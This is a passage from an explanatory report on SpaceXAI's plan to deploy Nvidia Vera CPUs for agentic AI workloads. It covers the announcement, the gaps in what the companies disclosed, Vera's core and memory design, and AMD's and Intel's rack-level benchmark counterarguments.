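# SpaceXAI's adoption of Nvidia Vera CPUs for agentic AI

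## What Nvidia and SpaceXAI announced

Vera is a general-purpose server processor designed by the American chip company Nvidia, which has marketed it for AI agents since March 2026. An agent is a system in which an AI model repeatedly chooses an action, an ordinary program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. In a press release of 24 August, Nvidia (2026) announced that SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, will use Vera for the work that agents do between calls to a model. The release also includes plans to expand the computing capacity behind SpaceXAI's Grok models with Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, and to put a version of those systems in a satellite.

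Data centers brought in $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue, about 93 per cent, in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Its customer, SpaceXAI, is a much younger organisation. SpaceX bought Musk's AI company xAI, the developer of Grok, in February 2026, according to Gerut's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (2026). Musk wanted the deal to help him build data centers in space, according to Tamsut's *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* (2026), so the satellite plan goes back at least to the merger.

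The merged AI division took the name SpaceXAI and runs two supercomputers in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, according to BeInCrypto's *Elon Musk Cheers NVIDIA’s Vera Launch After SpaceX Gets First Units*. It is already among the largest buyers of AI chips. With the GPUs it is set to add in 2026, it would have about 1.44 million in operation, according to Morales (2026) in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*. SpaceX has since raised its estimate for 2027 to about 13 gigawatts of data center capacity, according to Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026) in *Elon Is Doing It Again*.

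### What an agent needs a CPU for

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why an online shop charges the wrong total whenever a customer enters a discount code. The request goes to the model, which runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that perform many similar calculations at once. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. The model first outputs a tool call, which is a request for something outside the model, in this case a search of the shop's code for the word "discount".

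The search runs on a CPU (central processing unit), the general-purpose processor that also runs compilers, databases and web servers. A server CPU has dozens or hundreds of cores, each an independent computing unit, and a small search needs only one. The search finds three files. Their text goes back to the model, which produces a corrected line of code and another tool call, to run the shop's tests. Because nobody has checked the new line, the CPU sets up a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code cannot damage anything else, then builds the program and runs the tests there. Two tests fail. The model receives the error messages and produces a new version of the line, and every test passes on the second attempt.

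Another layer of ordinary software, called orchestration, also runs on the CPU throughout. It keeps track of the steps, starts the sandboxes and passes text between the model and its tools.

This agent's steps have to happen in order. The model cannot correct its mistake until the test results arrive, so a slow CPU slows the agent. The GPUs can work on other people's requests in the meantime, and they stand idle only if the operator doesn't have enough requests waiting.

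### The three plans in the release

Nvidia worded the plan for agent work most firmly, saying SpaceXAI "will deploy" Vera CPUs to orchestrate tools, execute code, process data and run simulations between model calls. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceXAI will deploy standalone Nvidia Vera CPUs for Grok's agentic workloads* (2026) describes these as standalone CPUs, meaning they are in their own servers rather than in a rack of GPUs. Nvidia's release does not use the word "standalone", but the reading is sound because the release lists the CPUs for agents separately from the Vera Rubin systems for Grok.

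The distinction matters because anyone who buys Vera Rubin gets Vera anyway. As Nvidia (2026) presented it in March, the platform combines seven chips, including the Vera CPU, the Rubin GPU and several networking chips. Its main product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, and buyers can't choose a different CPU for it. Agent work can run on any server, including one with an AMD or Intel chip, so a company that decides to run it on Vera is choosing that CPU specifically.

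In the summary at the top of the release, Nvidia says SpaceXAI "is expanding" the infrastructure behind Grok with Vera Rubin, but in the body it says SpaceXAI "plans to expand" it. Nvidia does not quantify the expansion beyond saying that SpaceXAI is heading "toward gigawatts" of computing capacity.

Both companies describe the satellite as a plan. SpaceXAI intends to base its first-generation Starmind satellite on an "optimized" NVL72, and Nvidia wrote that the two companies "are working to adapt" the hardware to orbit. Musk went further the same day, writing in an X post reproduced by Tom's Hardware that SpaceX, in partnership with Nvidia, "has designed" such a system.

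Executives at the two companies emphasized different benefits of Vera. Ian Buck, who heads Nvidia's hyperscale and high-performance computing business, focused on speed, saying Vera gives agents "the CPU performance to act in real time" when executing code, processing data and coordinating complex tasks. Mike Nicolls, the president of SpaceXAI, talked mostly about volume and efficiency. He expected Vera's performance and memory bandwidth (the amount of data a processor can move to and from memory each second) to let SpaceXAI run "enormous amounts" of orchestration and code while keeping the GPUs on their own work. He said this would lead to better agents and "more useful work from every watt of compute".

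The benefit Buck described would shorten the wait for the person whose bug the agent is fixing. Nicolls had in mind a gain per watt across a whole data center, which using more, slower cores might also deliver. Neither man gave a measurement from SpaceXAI's own agents.

### What the companies did not disclose

Tom's Hardware pointed out that neither company disclosed how many Vera CPUs SpaceXAI will install, what the deal is worth or when installation in the data centers begins. StorageReview's *SpaceXAI Adopts NVIDIA Vera CPUs for Grok* (2026) notes that the release also gives no launch date or capacity figure for the satellite. Musk gave the date in his post as the fourth quarter of 2027, with "significant scale" in 2028.

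The release also doesn't specify which data centers will get the CPUs or what share of SpaceXAI's agent work will move to them from its current processors. These gaps have drawn less comment than others.

The most serious of these gaps is the missing number of CPUs. Nvidia sells Vera both in two-socket servers and in racks of 256, and the announcement would be consistent with SpaceXAI using a handful of racks or hundreds of thousands of chips. By contrast, Nvidia published a planned configuration for Los Alamos National Laboratory's Mission supercomputer that includes 2,300 standalone Vera CPUs. Without a comparable figure for SpaceXAI, outsiders cannot tell whether it plans a large trial or a wholesale change of processor.

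In the legal text below the announcement, Nvidia says readers should not take it as "a commitment, promise, or legal obligation". Nvidia lists "SpaceXAI deploying Vera" among its forward-looking statements, the category in American securities law for expectations that may not come true, and disclaims any obligation to update these statements except where the law requires it. It also keeps the timing of its products at its "sole discretion" and rejects liability for late or failed delivery.

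Companies attach the forward-looking paragraph to most announcements. Nvidia's Vera releases of March and May include it, but not the paragraph about commitments and liability. Nvidia may have added that paragraph because the satellite hardware is still in development, but the paragraph applies to the whole release.

SpaceXAI did not issue the release and appears in it only through Nicolls's quotation. Any obligation for SpaceXAI to buy or for Nvidia to deliver would have to be in a purchase contract, and the release mentions no such contract.

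### From the launch to the order

Nvidia (2026) launched Vera on 16 March at its GTC conference in San Jose. The chip was already in full production, and systems from Nvidia's partners were due in the second half of the year. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, was one of the first companies to adopt Vera, for its coding agents. Nvidia was therefore already promoting Vera at launch for the use that SpaceXAI would announce in August.

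SpaceXAI got its first Vera system in May. In a blog post of 18 May, Nvidia (2026) described how Buck and his team hand-delivered servers to Anthropic, OpenAI, Oracle and SpaceXAI. At SpaceXAI's offices in Palo Alto, they showed Musk the inside of the machine, and he asked about its cores, memory layout and cooling. SpaceXAI was then "evaluating" Vera for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well each attempt scores, and for the simulations that go with it. The August release gave a somewhat different purpose, agentic applications. Both involve running a lot of code in sandboxes, so the tests in May may well have been relevant to the later decision, though neither company has published results from them.

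On 31 May, at another event in Taipei, Nvidia (2026) issued a release whose summary listed SpaceXAI among the AI labs "planning to adopt" Vera. But the body of the release listed it among several customers "exploring" Vera, which fits better with the evaluation Nvidia had described two weeks before. The August announcement was therefore a step forward, from a test to a stated intention to deploy. Three days after that announcement, Nvidia updated its May post to add that Buck had also delivered a first Vera server to AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

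The hardware has since begun to reach customers in quantity. Nvidia reported on 17 November that the Vera Rubin NVL72 had shipped, and the platform brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia also introduced a Vera rack for scientific computing that month. This suggests that Nvidia can deliver, but the evidence isn't specific to SpaceXAI. As of early December, there seem to be no public reports of Vera CPUs running in a SpaceXAI data center.

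### Who had ordered Vera before

Tom's Hardware called SpaceXAI the second hyperscaler (an operator of very large data centers) to commit to standalone Vera, after Meta. Other coverage and Nvidia's own lists indicate that CoreWeave, Oracle or Alibaba were earlier customers. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each company had agreed to.

Meta's commitment was mainly to an older chip. In February it confirmed that it would run servers containing only Grace, Nvidia's previous CPU, with Vera to follow "as soon as 2027". Nvidia named Meta in March among the companies working with it to deploy Vera, but left it out of the corresponding lists on 31 May. This is weak evidence that Meta was the first large customer for standalone Vera, but it shows that Nvidia was selling CPUs without GPUs well before Vera.

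CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, has the earliest claim to being the first standalone Vera customer. On 26 January, CoreWeave (2026) and Nvidia jointly announced that CoreWeave would adopt Nvidia's CPU platform and that Nvidia had invested $2 billion in CoreWeave's shares. Tom's Hardware wrote at the time that CoreWeave was "apparently the first" customer to get Vera as a standalone unit. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026) more cautiously described CoreWeave as "among the first" to deploy forthcoming Nvidia products. Because of Nvidia's investment, CoreWeave's adoption is weaker evidence of Vera's merits than adoption by a customer with no such tie.

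Only Oracle named a quantity. Karan Batta, who leads product management for its cloud business, said that Oracle planned to deploy "hundreds of thousands" of Vera CPUs beginning in 2026. Nvidia published the remark in its post about the hand-delivered CPU servers, which suggests he meant standalone machines, but Batta did not say so. Some of the CPUs may be in systems with GPUs, since every NVL72 rack contains 36 Vera CPUs.

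Alibaba's case is the weakest. In March, Nvidia listed it among the cloud providers planning to deploy Vera but gave no quantity. By the end of May, Alibaba too had dropped off the list, and Nvidia didn't explain why.

CoreWeave was thus earlier than SpaceXAI, and Oracle had announced a bigger plan than any SpaceXAI has made public. But of the three AI labs that received a server in May, SpaceXAI appears to be the first for which Nvidia announced a deployment and not just an evaluation.

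### What is in dispute

The value of the decision to SpaceXAI depends on four questions. The first is how much of an agent's running time is spent on CPU work, since a faster CPU cannot shorten the rest. The second is whether agents gain more from faster cores or from more of them, which is disputed. Nvidia claims only the speed advantage, saying that Vera finishes tasks up to 1.8 times faster than the x86 processors made by AMD and Intel. The third is what SpaceXAI gains and risks by relying on a single supplier, since SpaceX has made what Leong (2026), in *NVIDIA Wins Exclusive SpaceX Pact For Space-Based AI Servers*, called an exclusive hardware commitment to Nvidia. The fourth is whether a rack built for a water-cooled hall on Earth can be made to work in orbit, which nobody has yet shown. In orbit, the rack must shed its heat through radiators, and no technician can reach it.

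## Nvidia's case for a processor built for agents

Nvidia's case is that cloud companies rent out processors by the core and by the hour, so they want as many cores per chip as they can get for the money. It argued in July that chip makers met this demand by giving up silicon that would have made each core faster, and it thinks agents need faster cores.

Extra cores would let the operator run more agents at once, but the agent fixing the online shop's totals would wait just as long for its test results. In a briefing described in HotHardware's *NVIDIA Vera CPU Performance Claims And Olympus Core Architecture Revealed*, Nvidia said a single session could involve hundreds of trips between GPU and CPU. If an agent makes 300 tool calls and each takes two seconds on the CPU, the waits total ten minutes. Cores 1.5 times as fast would cut that to under seven.

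In March, Nvidia had linked the argument to Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a job can save no more time than that part took. As GPUs get faster, the CPU's steps make up a growing share of the job's total time, though Vera can save no more than the time those steps take.

A data center processor for agents needs more than fast cores, which good desktop processors also have. Thousands of sandboxes run side by side in a data center, and the cores of each chip share its power, cache and memory. Nvidia therefore emphasizes loaded single-thread performance, the speed of one thread (a single stream of instructions) while all the chip's other cores are busy. It also calls for enough memory bandwidth for every core and predictable delays.

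The case for predictable delays is clearest in reinforcement learning, which SpaceXAI was testing Vera for in May. Each round of training uses scores from thousands of programs run on CPUs, and the rounds follow a tight schedule. According to Nvidia's March post, some CPU jobs finish too late to count, so their work is wasted and the model learns more slowly. The problem is tail latency, the delay of the slowest few per cent of tasks, which can be high even when the average delay is low.

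Nvidia has since extended its case from speed to energy efficiency. In *Vera Delivers the Best of Both Worlds*, Coutand (2026) compares processors for a 100-megawatt data center and credits Vera with 1.6 times as many agents per watt as the fastest x86 chip and twice the agent speed of the most energy-efficient one. Each figure therefore compares Vera with a chip chosen for its strength on the other measure.

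### A tool call inside one core

Vera has 88 cores of a design called Olympus. They run programs compiled for the Arm instruction set (the basic operations a program can use), while AMD's and Intel's server chips use the x86 set.

Suppose the shop's software is written in Python and the agent has just asked to run its tests. A CPU cannot run Python directly, so another program, the interpreter, reads each operation in the script and jumps to the machine instructions that carry it out.

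The core must first fetch those instructions and decode them, working out what operation each one requires. Olympus can decode 10 instructions per clock cycle, compared with eight for AMD's Zen 5 core and six for the cores in Intel's Granite Rapids, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU in Detail*. These figures somewhat overstate Olympus's advantage, because x86 cores typically keep recently decoded instructions in a small cache and can skip the decoder when they need them again. Nvidia argues in a July white paper, reproduced in GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture*, that such a cache loses its value when a program's code outgrows it, as the code of interpreters and compilers can.

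A wide decoder is useful only if the next instructions are known, and with Python they often aren't. The interpreter constantly jumps to different parts of its code, and the shop's own code adds branches such as "if the customer has entered a discount code". If the core waited for each branch to be resolved, the decoder would sit idle. Instead, a branch predictor selects the likelier path and the core continues along it. If the prediction was wrong, the core discards that work and returns to the branch.

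Nvidia designed its neural branch predictor for branches that depend on a long history of earlier ones, which simpler predictors get wrong. It can also handle two taken branches (jumps that skip the next instruction in sequence) per clock cycle. Nvidia calls the design novel but has disclosed little about how it works, and research on neural branch prediction goes back to the late 1990s, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* points out.

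Once instructions are decoded, they may have to wait for data. One of the tests reads an item's price from memory, takes off the discount and adds tax. The core can't work out the discount before the price arrives, and a read from main memory can take hundreds of cycles. Out-of-order execution uses that time to run later instructions that don't need the price, such as those that read the next item. A reorder buffer keeps track of them so that the results still take effect in the original order. The size of this buffer determines how far ahead the core can look for such instructions. ServeTheHome's *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA’s Vera CPU* notes that this size is among the figures Nvidia has not disclosed.

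Olympus can also avoid some waits that out-of-order execution can't. Suppose the program looks up the tax rate for every item and gets 20 per cent each time. With value prediction, the core can proceed with 20 per cent before the lookup finishes and check the figure afterwards. Memory renaming helps when the program stores a running total and reads it straight back. The core passes the number directly to the instruction that needs it, without waiting for it to go through memory. AMD's recent cores also use memory renaming.

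The core then executes the instructions in 18 pipelines: eight for whole numbers and branches, six for vectors (rows of numbers processed together) and four for reading and writing memory. Like the earlier stages, the pipelines are meant to raise the number of instructions completed per clock cycle. A chip maker can also speed up a core by running its clock faster, but that takes more power and is harder to sustain when every core is working. A wide core therefore suits Nvidia's emphasis on *loaded* performance.

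### Getting data to the core

Each core has 96 KB of very fast memory for data, called a level 1 cache, and a slower 2 MB level 2 cache. All 88 cores share a 164 MB level 3 cache. Data that isn't in any of these caches has to come from main memory.

Prefetchers try to load data before the program needs it. If the test goes through a basket item by item, an ordinary prefetcher detects the regular pattern and loads the next few entries. Prices are harder to prefetch because each basket entry contains a product number, and the price is stored in another table at the position given by that number. Product 8,112 may follow product 37, so the reads from the price table have no visible pattern.

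The graph prefetcher is built for this two-step lookup. Once it detects that numbers from one list lead to addresses in another, it reads ahead in the basket, calculates where the next prices are stored and fetches them. It is named after mathematical graphs, which are networks of linked items that programs often store this way. Nvidia expects agents to benefit when they follow dependencies between pieces of code or search an index.

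An on-chip network that Nvidia calls the Scalable Coherency Fabric carries data between the cores, the shared cache and the memory controllers. Its bisection bandwidth, the amount of data that can cross from one half of the network to the other each second, is 3.4 TB/s. A single busy core could in principle fill much of the shared cache, but when all 88 are busy, an equal share is only about 1.9 MB, slightly less than each core's private level 2 cache. Tom's Hardware notes that the top AMD and Intel chips have considerably more level 3 cache than Vera.

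Nvidia relies more heavily on main memory. Vera uses LPDDR5X, a low-power type also used in phones and laptops, on removable modules close to the processor. The memory transfers 128 bytes at a time, 9.6 billion times a second, for a total of 1,229 GB/s (about 1.2 TB/s). That is about 14 GB/s for each of the 88 cores, the figure Nvidia gives. Nvidia measured 12.7 GB/s per core on Vera, about 91 per cent of that peak, and 3.1 GB/s on a competing x86 chip.

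Part of this lead comes from having fewer cores to share the memory bandwidth. If Vera had 128 cores, like the AMD chip in Nvidia's July benchmarks, the same memory would supply 9.4 GB/s per core. The lead may also be short-lived, since ServeTheHome expected an 88-core version of AMD's next generation, Venice, to come within 10 to 20 per cent of Vera's bandwidth.

The power saving is easier to attribute to the memory itself. Nvidia says a full set of it uses 30 to 40 watts, compared with well over 100 watts for memory in many large conventional servers. An operator with a fixed supply of electricity could use the difference to power GPUs.

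A small test suite run by the shop's agent would probably use far less than 13.6 GB/s, and it would gain more from shorter delays than from more bandwidth. An agent that searches a large database could use far more of that bandwidth.

### One die for all the cores

Most large server processors now combine several pieces of silicon, called dies. According to ServeTheHome, AMD's EPYC chips have up to 16 small dies of cores around a central input/output die, and Intel's Xeons have up to three dies of cores. Small dies are cheaper to make, and a manufacturer can build a bigger chip by adding more of them.

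The disadvantage is that moving data between dies takes time. On such an AMD chip, a core that needs data held by a core on another die sends its request through the central die, and the answer comes back the same way. The delay depends on where the two cores are. Nvidia calls this delay a "chiplet tax".

To limit these differences, an operator can divide a many-die processor into zones, each with its own nearby memory, and keep every program in one zone. A large two-socket x86 server can have up to 32 zones, according to Nvidia. A two-socket Vera server has two, one per processor, so the operator has much less to tune.

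Vera has six dies because the whole design was too big for a chip-making machine to print in one exposure, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera CPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Nvidia moved the memory controllers and most of the input and output to separate dies but kept all 88 cores and their shared cache on one. When Nvidia calls Vera "monolithic", it means this compute die.

Nvidia measured delays between cores up to 50 per cent lower than on x86 chips. Tom's Hardware found from the same data that AMD was slightly faster between cores in the same cluster and Vera was much faster across the whole chip. Lower delays across the chip help programs whose threads exchange a lot of data, such as large databases. The benefit is less obvious for the sandboxes in Nvidia's March post, where a single core often runs each job from beginning to end. Such a sandbox exchanges little data with other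 cores, but the layout gives it steadier access to cache and memory.

The single die also limits how many cores Nvidia can include. AMD can add another die of cores, but Nvidia has to fit everything into one lithography exposure, and wide cores take up a lot of room.

### How two threads share a core

Even a good core spends time waiting, and simultaneous multithreading (SMT) uses that time by keeping two threads on the core at once. While the shop's tests wait for memory, another thread can use the arithmetic units, perhaps to write the sandbox's log.

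In ordinary SMT, the two threads share most of the same resources. This keeps the hardware busy but makes each thread's speed depend on what the other is doing. If the second thread belongs to another agent that is compiling a large program, it may push the shop's data out of the cache and take up decoder time. Cloud operators call this the noisy neighbor problem. The shop's tests might take two seconds on one run and three on the next for reasons unrelated to its code.

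Vera's version, spatial multithreading, gives each thread a fixed share of the core. The even numbers of pipelines in Olympus make it easy to split. Nvidia's *Olympus CPU Core Software Optimization Guide* (2025) states that running two threads effectively halves the maximum throughput of each, except for a few operations for which each thread has its own pipeline. A thread can carry out eight simple additions and four memory reads per cycle when it has the core to itself, but only four additions and two reads when another thread is active.

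Real programs rarely reach those maximums, so a thread on half of such a wide core should lose some speed, but less than half. An operator can run either 88 threads at full speed or 176 slower ones, and Nvidia's specifications list both numbers.

Outsiders disagree about how new this is. HotHardware wondered whether the term was just marketing for ordinary SMT. Tom's Hardware accepted that Nvidia divides the core but could not tell whether one thread can use resources the other leaves idle. If it can't, part of the core will sit unused whenever the second thread has little to do. ServeTheHome reported from Nvidia's presentation in August that the fixed split delivers the same performance as traditional SMT with less interference.

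The split also applies only within each core. All threads on the chip still share the level 3 cache and main memory, although Vera lets software limit how much of each a job can use.

The fixed shares have already caused trouble. Linux, which assigns tasks to cores, detected speed differences of about 5 per cent between Vera's cores and switched to a method for chips with unequal cores. That method did not check whether a core's other thread was busy, so it could put two demanding tasks on one core while another was idle. In April Andrea Righi of Nvidia and K Prateek Nayak proposed a fix in LKML's *sched/fair* (2026), a series of patches on the Linux kernel mailing list. They wrote that without it, demanding programs could lose up to about half their speed.

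On a matrix arithmetic test with one task per core, the patches raised performance from 5,478 to 9,259 billion operations a second. On a web server test that kept every thread busy, they raised throughput by less than 2 per cent but cut the delay of the slowest 1 per cent of requests by about a quarter. The predictable delays that Nvidia promises therefore depend on the operating system as well as the chip.

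In its July benchmarks, Nvidia ran 352 copies of each test on two Vera chips with a total of 176 cores, or two copies per core. Tom's Hardware quotes the company as saying it divided the results by the number of physical cores, with simultaneous multithreading (SMT) on for both Vera and its rival. Nvidia's headline figures therefore give the combined output of two threads on a loaded core. They are a fair measure of a busy server, but they don't show how fast one agent's test run would be with a core to itself.

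### What changed from Grace

Vera's predecessor, Grace, had a similar overall design: Arm cores, low-power memory, a large shared cache and a fast link to Nvidia's GPUs. Grace used Arm's standard Neoverse V2 cores, which other companies could also license. Vera's core, Olympus, is the first Nvidia has designed itself in almost a decade. Competitors can't buy the design, and according to ServeTheHome, using it lowers the royalties Nvidia pays to Arm.

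| | Grace | Vera |
|---|---|---|
| Core design | Arm Neoverse V2 | Nvidia Olympus |
| Cores / threads | 72 / 72 | 88 / 176 |
| Instructions decoded per cycle | 6 | 10 |
| Level 2 cache per core | 1 MB | 2 MB |
| Shared level 3 cache | 114 MB | 164 MB |
| Memory bandwidth | up to 512 GB/s | up to 1.2 TB/s |
| Memory bandwidth per core | about 7 GB/s | about 14 GB/s |
| Memory capacity | up to 480 GB | up to 1.5 TB |
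| Link to GPU | 900 GB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Rated power | 250 W | 250–450 W |

The number of cores rose by only 22 per cent, while bandwidth per core nearly doubled. Nvidia says instructions per cycle rose by 50 per cent. That is a large gain for one generation, though almost four years passed between the two chips.

### Host processor or separate server

One of Vera's two jobs is to serve as the host processor for the GPUs in a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, where it prepares their data, starts their programs and coordinates their work. Each rack has 36 Vera chips with 88 cores each, for a total of 3,168 cores, or 44 per GPU. NVLink-C2C connects the CPUs to the GPUs at 1.8 TB/s, counting both directions. The link is coherent, so a CPU and a GPU can use each other's memory without software copying the data first.

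Standalone Vera has no GPU connected over NVLink-C2C. In a two-socket server, the link joins the two Vera chips instead. Companies including Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro sell standalone Vera servers, and Nvidia has designed a liquid-cooled rack for buyers who want thousands of cores.

That rack contains 256 Vera chips and therefore 22,528 cores, about seven times as many as an NVL72. Nvidia advertises that it can run "more than 22,500" environments at once, which is one sandbox per core. With the 200 TB of memory Nvidia recommends, each sandbox would have about 9 GB. The processors alone would draw between 64 and 115 kilowatts, depending on the power setting. The rack uses the same power and cooling arrangements as the NVL72, so a company already installing an NVL72 can put this rack beside it.

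Most of Nvidia's case applies to standalone Vera because it concerns features of the chip itself: core speed, bandwidth per core, the single compute die, how cores are divided between threads, and the low-power memory. The argument about the GPU link does not apply, because a standalone server sends its results to the GPUs over the data center's network. This hardly matters for the shop's agent, since a list of failed tests is a few kilobytes of text.

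The August release's phrase "keeping GPUs fed" also means something different for a standalone server. A host processor feeds GPUs by moving data into them, while a standalone server can only help by finishing tool calls sooner, and only when the GPUs would otherwise be idle.

Nvidia also argues that standalone Vera is convenient, because a company that already has Vera in its NVL72 racks can use the same compiled software on its standalone servers. This would apply to SpaceXAI as it expands on Vera Rubin. For a company whose programs all run on x86, convenience favors staying with x86. An executive at one of Nvidia's partners expects that problem for a line of GPU servers with Vera as host, due in the first half of 2027. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia Puts Enterprise Pressure On Intel, AMD With Vera RTX Pro Servers*, that many business customers are new to Arm and comfortable with x86.

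### "The first CPU built for AI agents"

In March Nvidia called Vera the first processor "purpose-built for the age of agentic AI and reinforcement learning". By August the company had shortened this to "the first CPU built for AI agents".

No part of the chip seems useful only to agents. Compilers, databases and web servers all benefit from a wide decoder and a good branch predictor, and ServeTheHome found the Olympus core "not wildly different from other high-end CPUs". HotHardware put its decoder width in the same range as that of Apple's M5, a chip for personal computers. The low-power memory, the fabric and the coherent GPU link all come from Grace, which Nvidia designed mainly to drive its GPUs.

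The graph prefetcher seems more unusual, since ServeTheHome knew of nothing similar from AMD or Intel, but that doesn't make it specific to agents. Nvidia demonstrated it with PageRank, a method of ranking web pages by their links, and recommended it in a July post on the Olympus core for "data-intensive graph and analytics workloads".

Spatial multithreading probably comes closest. A sandbox typically runs one main program and many small background jobs, such as timers, logging and network traffic. A second thread with its own share of the core can handle those jobs without disturbing the main program. But any cloud provider with several customers on one chip would want the same feature.

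Vera's early users are just as varied. The Texas Advanced Computing Center tested it on six scientific applications, and Redpanda, a data company, tested it on streams of messages. Nvidia also uses ordinary programs to represent agent work, including compilers and a Python interpreter, which is reasonable because agents run ordinary programs.

"Built for agents" is a fair description of Nvidia's priorities. The company used Vera's chip area for 88 wide cores instead of a larger number of narrow ones, and gave each core an unusual amount of memory bandwidth. Its next CPU, Rosa, will continue in this direction, with faster cores that take up no more space. The claim that Vera is the first such processor is harder to defend, because AMD and Intel already sell some chips designed for speed and others for density. Nvidia itself made that distinction in November, when it compared Vera with "fast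 and dense x86 parts".

Because Vera is a general-purpose chip, SpaceXAI can use it for other work if its agents turn out to need something else. Being general-purpose also puts Vera in direct competition with chips from AMD and Intel. ServeTheHome expected Vera to beat current server chips on single-thread speed, but judged that AMD's and Intel's densest chips could already do more work in total.

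## AMD's and Intel's case for more cores per rack

Each rack in a data center has fixed power, cooling and floor space. AMD and Intel argue that operators should therefore judge processors by how much work a full rack can do. AMD's June 2026 blog post *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* makes this argument most fully, stating that tests of single components "do not describe what a customer can deploy".

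Suppose two racks draw the same power. One has 10,000 cores that each finish the online shop's tests in two seconds, and the other has 20,000 slower cores that each take three. With every core busy, the first rack completes 5,000 test runs a second and the other about 6,700. The shop's programmer waits one second longer with the slower cores, but the operator can serve a third more agents with the same electricity, which is the kind of gain per watt Nicolls hoped for. If demand exceeds the first rack's capacity, its agents have to queue for a free core, and the programmer may wait longer there despite the faster cores.

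Agents also create work outside their sandboxes, in databases, caches, web servers and orchestration software. AMD argues that this load grows with the number of agents running, regardless of model size. Most of it is separate requests that any free core can handle. AMD adds that its customers already run this software on x86 servers and would not have to adapt it to Arm.

### AMD's model of a 100-kilowatt rack

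AMD's *Performance Projections Methodology* (2026) gives the calculation behind the blog post. It covers Vera, Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P, AMD's 192-core EPYC 9965 and the 256-core version of AMD's next-generation Venice, which was not yet on sale.

AMD compared racks of two-socket servers, giving each rack a power budget of 100 kilowatts. It estimated that a Xeon or EPYC 9965 server draws 1.18 times as much power as a Vera server, and a Venice server 1.41 times as much. At those ratios, a rack could run about 85 Xeon or EPYC 9965 servers, or 71 Venice servers, for every 100 Vera servers.

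AMD then multiplied the number of servers by the performance of one server on each of six workloads, and combined the six results using the geometric mean (the sixth root of their product). The table gives every figure relative to Vera, which would be 1 in each row.

| Relative to Vera | Xeon 6980P (128 cores) | EPYC 9965 (192 cores) | Venice (256 cores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per server | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.41 |
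| Servers per rack | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Work per rack: integer throughput (SPEC CPU 2017) | 1.47 | 1.60 | 2.40 |
| Work per rack: relational database (TPROC-C) | 1.99 | 2.91 | 4.05 |
| Work per rack: Java on servers | 2.34 | 2.93 | 3.76 |
| Work per rack: in-memory cache (Memcached) | 0.93 | 2.49 | 3.47 |
| Work per rack: web server (NGINX) | 1.18 | 2.37 | 3.30 |
| Work per rack: key-value store (Redis) | 1.31 | 2.23 | 3.10 |
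| Geometric mean of the six | 1.46 | 2.37 | 3.30 |

The integer throughput row is based on ordinary programs chosen by the benchmarking organisation SPEC. A server typically runs one copy of a program on each thread, and the score reflects the combined work of all the copies. In a result SPEC (2026) published for the newer 2026 edition of the benchmark, a two-socket EPYC 9965 server ran 768 copies of the SQLite database at once and finished in 427 seconds.

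AMD's paper gives this row only per rack, but it can be rebuilt from the scores AMD presented in July. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* lists 4,900 for Venice, 3,240 for the EPYC 9965, 2,510 for the Xeon and 1,459 for Vera. The Venice and Vera scores are AMD's own estimates. Venice therefore does 3.36 times as much work per server as Vera. Multiplying by 0.71 gives 2.38 per rack, close to the 2.40 in the table. The same steps give 1.46 for the Xeon, which also matches.

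For the EPYC 9965 they give 1.89, above the 1.60 in the table. AMD may have used an older score for that chip in June. The lower figure understates AMD's own chip, but correcting it would raise the chip's overall lead only from 2.37 to about 2.4.

### How much depends on the estimate for Vera

AMD did not have a Vera to test, so it estimated Vera's performance from its results for Nvidia's previous CPU, Grace, which AMD (2024) had compared with an earlier EPYC generation. It multiplied those results by 1.63, the average gain that the hardware site Phoronix measured from Grace to Vera. AMD used the same factor for all six workloads, although a chip with twice the memory bandwidth per core would presumably gain more on some programs than on others.

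The EPYC 9965 would keep its lead even with a large error here. To match it, Vera would have to be 2.37 × 1.63, or about 3.9, times as fast as Grace. Nvidia's figures of 22 per cent more cores and 50 per cent more instructions per cycle multiply to only about 1.8, before any gain from clock speed or a second thread on each core. At 1.8, the EPYC 9965 rack would still do more than twice as much work as the Vera rack. To match Venice, Vera would need to be about 5.4 times as fast as Grace.

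The Xeon's lead is much less secure, because a factor of 2.4 would cancel it. Nvidia has pointed out that Vera beat a 128-core x86 processor by a factor of 1.5 in the Phoronix tests from which AMD took its 1.63. In July Nvidia also published a score of 925 for a two-socket Vera server on the 2026 edition of the SPEC test. AMD's own results on that edition put Venice 2.24 times ahead of Vera and 2.37 times ahead of the Xeon, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD shares first official benchmarks for EPYC 'Venice' CPUs, targets Nvidia*. A Xeon server is therefore about 5 per cent slower than a Vera server. After adjusting for power, the Xeon rack does about 20 per cent less work than the Vera rack, whereas the June model had it 47 per cent ahead.

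Compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, probably explain part of this reversal. For the 2017 edition, AMD and Intel each used their own highly tuned compiler, while AMD assumed GCC, a general-purpose compiler, for Vera. For the 2026 edition, AMD and Nvidia both used GCC. Tom's Hardware warned that AMD's later comparisons with Vera still mix data from different sources and sometimes different GCC versions.

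The newer score also reduces Venice's lead per rack from 2.40, in the integer row of the June model, to about 1.6. That corresponds to a lead of 2.24 per server.

### The estimates of power

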